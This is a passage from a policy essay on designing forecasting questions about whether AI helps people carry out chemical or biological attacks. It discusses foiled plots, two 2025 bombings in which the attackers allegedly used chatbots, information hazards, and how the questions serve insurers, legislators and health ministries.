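| No announced plot | 96% | 77% | 0.80 |
| At least one epidemic | 0.7% | 4.9% | 6.6 |
| No epidemic | 99.3% | 95.1% | 0.96 |

A foiled plot would be almost as strong a sign of higher risk as an epidemic, but it is nearly five times as likely to occur and would not require any deaths. A year without a foiled plot would also be more informative than a year without an epidemic.

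This depends heavily on how well the police find plots and whether they disclose them. If companies that monitor chatbots begin reporting users, as OpenAI has said it may in extreme cases, the police could find twice as many plots even if the number of plotters stayed the same. The chance of an announced plot without any uplift would then rise to 7.4%, and the ratio would fall from about 6 to 3. Secrecy causes the opposite error. A security service may keep a foiled plot out of the courts to protect an informant, and a forecaster would then wrongly record a year without a plot.

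Two American cases from 2025 show what investigators can establish about AI's role in an attack. Both involved explosives, not chemical or biological weapons. On 1 January a soldier blew up a car outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and within a week the sheriff announced that the soldier had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against illegal acts. He was also in the Army's special forces, so he was far from a novice.

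In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The next month, federal prosecutors alleged in court papers that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The bomber died in the blast, and the man accused of helping him died in custody soon after, so no trial will test the allegation. In both cases the evidence of AI use became public within weeks, but nobody showed that the attack would have failed without it.

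The Manifold question handles such cases better than most, because it counts a foiled attempt only if the perpetrator had no scientific education after high school and investigators or courts conclude that AI "materially enabled" the attempt. Prosecutors have little reason to show this, since they must prove what the defendant did and intended, and a jury does not need to know whether he could have managed with a search engine. Question writers may therefore do better to ask about facts found in ordinary court records, such as the defendant's training and whether he used a chatbot, and let forecasters judge AI's contribution.

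Small chemical attacks may be common enough to reveal a large increase within a few years. A question that resolves only after an attack, with a low threshold, may therefore be the best early warning available for decisions about larger chemical attacks later.

### Questions that spread dangerous ideas

Asking specialists which event would most increase the danger is a good way to find leading indicators, but it also produces a list of the obstacles attackers still face. Publishing that list, with forecasts of when each obstacle will be overcome, might help attackers more than it helps officials. Biosecurity researchers call this an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

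The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament kept catastrophic pathogens out of the team discussions for this reason. Participants usually explained their forecasts in writing, but on this subject they gave only probabilities, according to a post by Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute.

The restriction made one result harder to explain. Experts put the risk from engineered pathogens higher than superforecasters did, though the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for the routes the tournament covered, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one group may not have connected its overall estimate to its estimates for the routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind. Written reasons might have shown which explanation was right.

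Forecasting questions are safer when they cover information that is already public and helps nobody do harm. Williams suggests forecasting the share of DNA-synthesis companies that voluntarily screen customers and orders, the number of virology graduates, and AI's progress in understanding biology. A question about a laboratory trial can cover the share of novices who complete "the core tasks" without describing those tasks. Where the details matter, a small vetted panel can forecast in private and publish only its probabilities.

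However, secrecy makes these questions harder to resolve. OpenAI published a summary of its internal report on ChatGPT agent's safeguards but kept the full report private because parts of it could help attackers. The AI Lab Watch post says that a claim to have met OpenAI's High standard for security is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". A question that depends on a secret document needs a trusted person who can read it and announce the answer. Government institutes could do this if developers gave them access.

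### Matching questions to decisions

The four kinds of event serve different people, and some decisions need none of them.

| Decision | Most useful early question | Value of a forecast on an attack-resolved question |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company decides whether to release a model | Will tests show that the model falls short of the next threshold, and does a repeat trial support those tests? | Almost none, because it does not concern any particular model |
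| A legislature decides whether to require screening of DNA orders | What share of companies will screen without a law, and will novices with AI succeed in a repeat trial? | Moderate, if the question covers engineered agents |
| A health ministry decides how much to spend on stockpiles of countermeasures | How many international health emergencies will kill at least 10,000 people? | High, if the question covers every cause |
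| An insurer prices cover for attacks, or for an AI developer's liability | Will courts hold AI developers liable for smaller harms? | Very high, if the criteria match the policy |

A company about to release a model needs a result within days or weeks. It can also act on a forecast about its own next model, as Anthropic did when it prepared ASL-3 safeguards before they were needed.

Screening DNA orders works against attackers whether or not they use AI, so a legislator can use a forecast of engineered attacks that doesn't separate the two groups. The share of companies that already screen helps show how much a law could add, but the benefit isn't proportional to the increase in that share. If one company refuses an attacker, the attacker will look for another, so raising the share from 80% to 90% might achieve little, while getting the remaining companies to screen might achieve a lot.

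A stockpile of masks or broad-spectrum medicines is useful whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Natural epidemics have killed at least 100,000 people several times in the past century, which suggests a chance of roughly 5% each year. By the specialists' figures, AI would add 1.2 percentage points to that, which matters but does not change the basic case for a stockpile. The ministry therefore needs a forecast of the total risk, which an attack-resolved question would provide if its criteria also counted natural outbreaks. It can buy based on the current forecast, without waiting for the question to resolve. Forecasts for choosing a medicine against one particular engineered agent, however, should be kept private.

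Attack-resolved questions are most clearly useful to insurers, whose own contracts pay out after an attack. Suppose a policy pays $100 million after any large human-caused epidemic. At the specialists' higher rate of 1.5% a year, the expected payout is $1.5 million a year, and AI matters to the insurer only as one influence on that rate. A policy of the same size covering an AI developer's liability would pay only if a court also held the developer responsible. If AI accounts for 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points and investigators could establish its role in a quarter of those attacks, the chance of a payout is at most about 0.3% a year, and the expected payout is at most about $300,000 a year.

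For that second policy, the strict question that requires investigators to credit an attack to AI is the right one. It tends to resolve "no" after attacks that did depend on AI, which makes it a poor measure of uplift, but the insurer would not have to pay in those cases either. The policy limit also removes much of Taleb's objection to forecasting a single probability. The insurer loses $100 million however many people die, so it needs little more than the probability of crossing the threshold. Victims and the government bear the harm above the limit, and an official planning for that harm cannot rely on the insurer's price.
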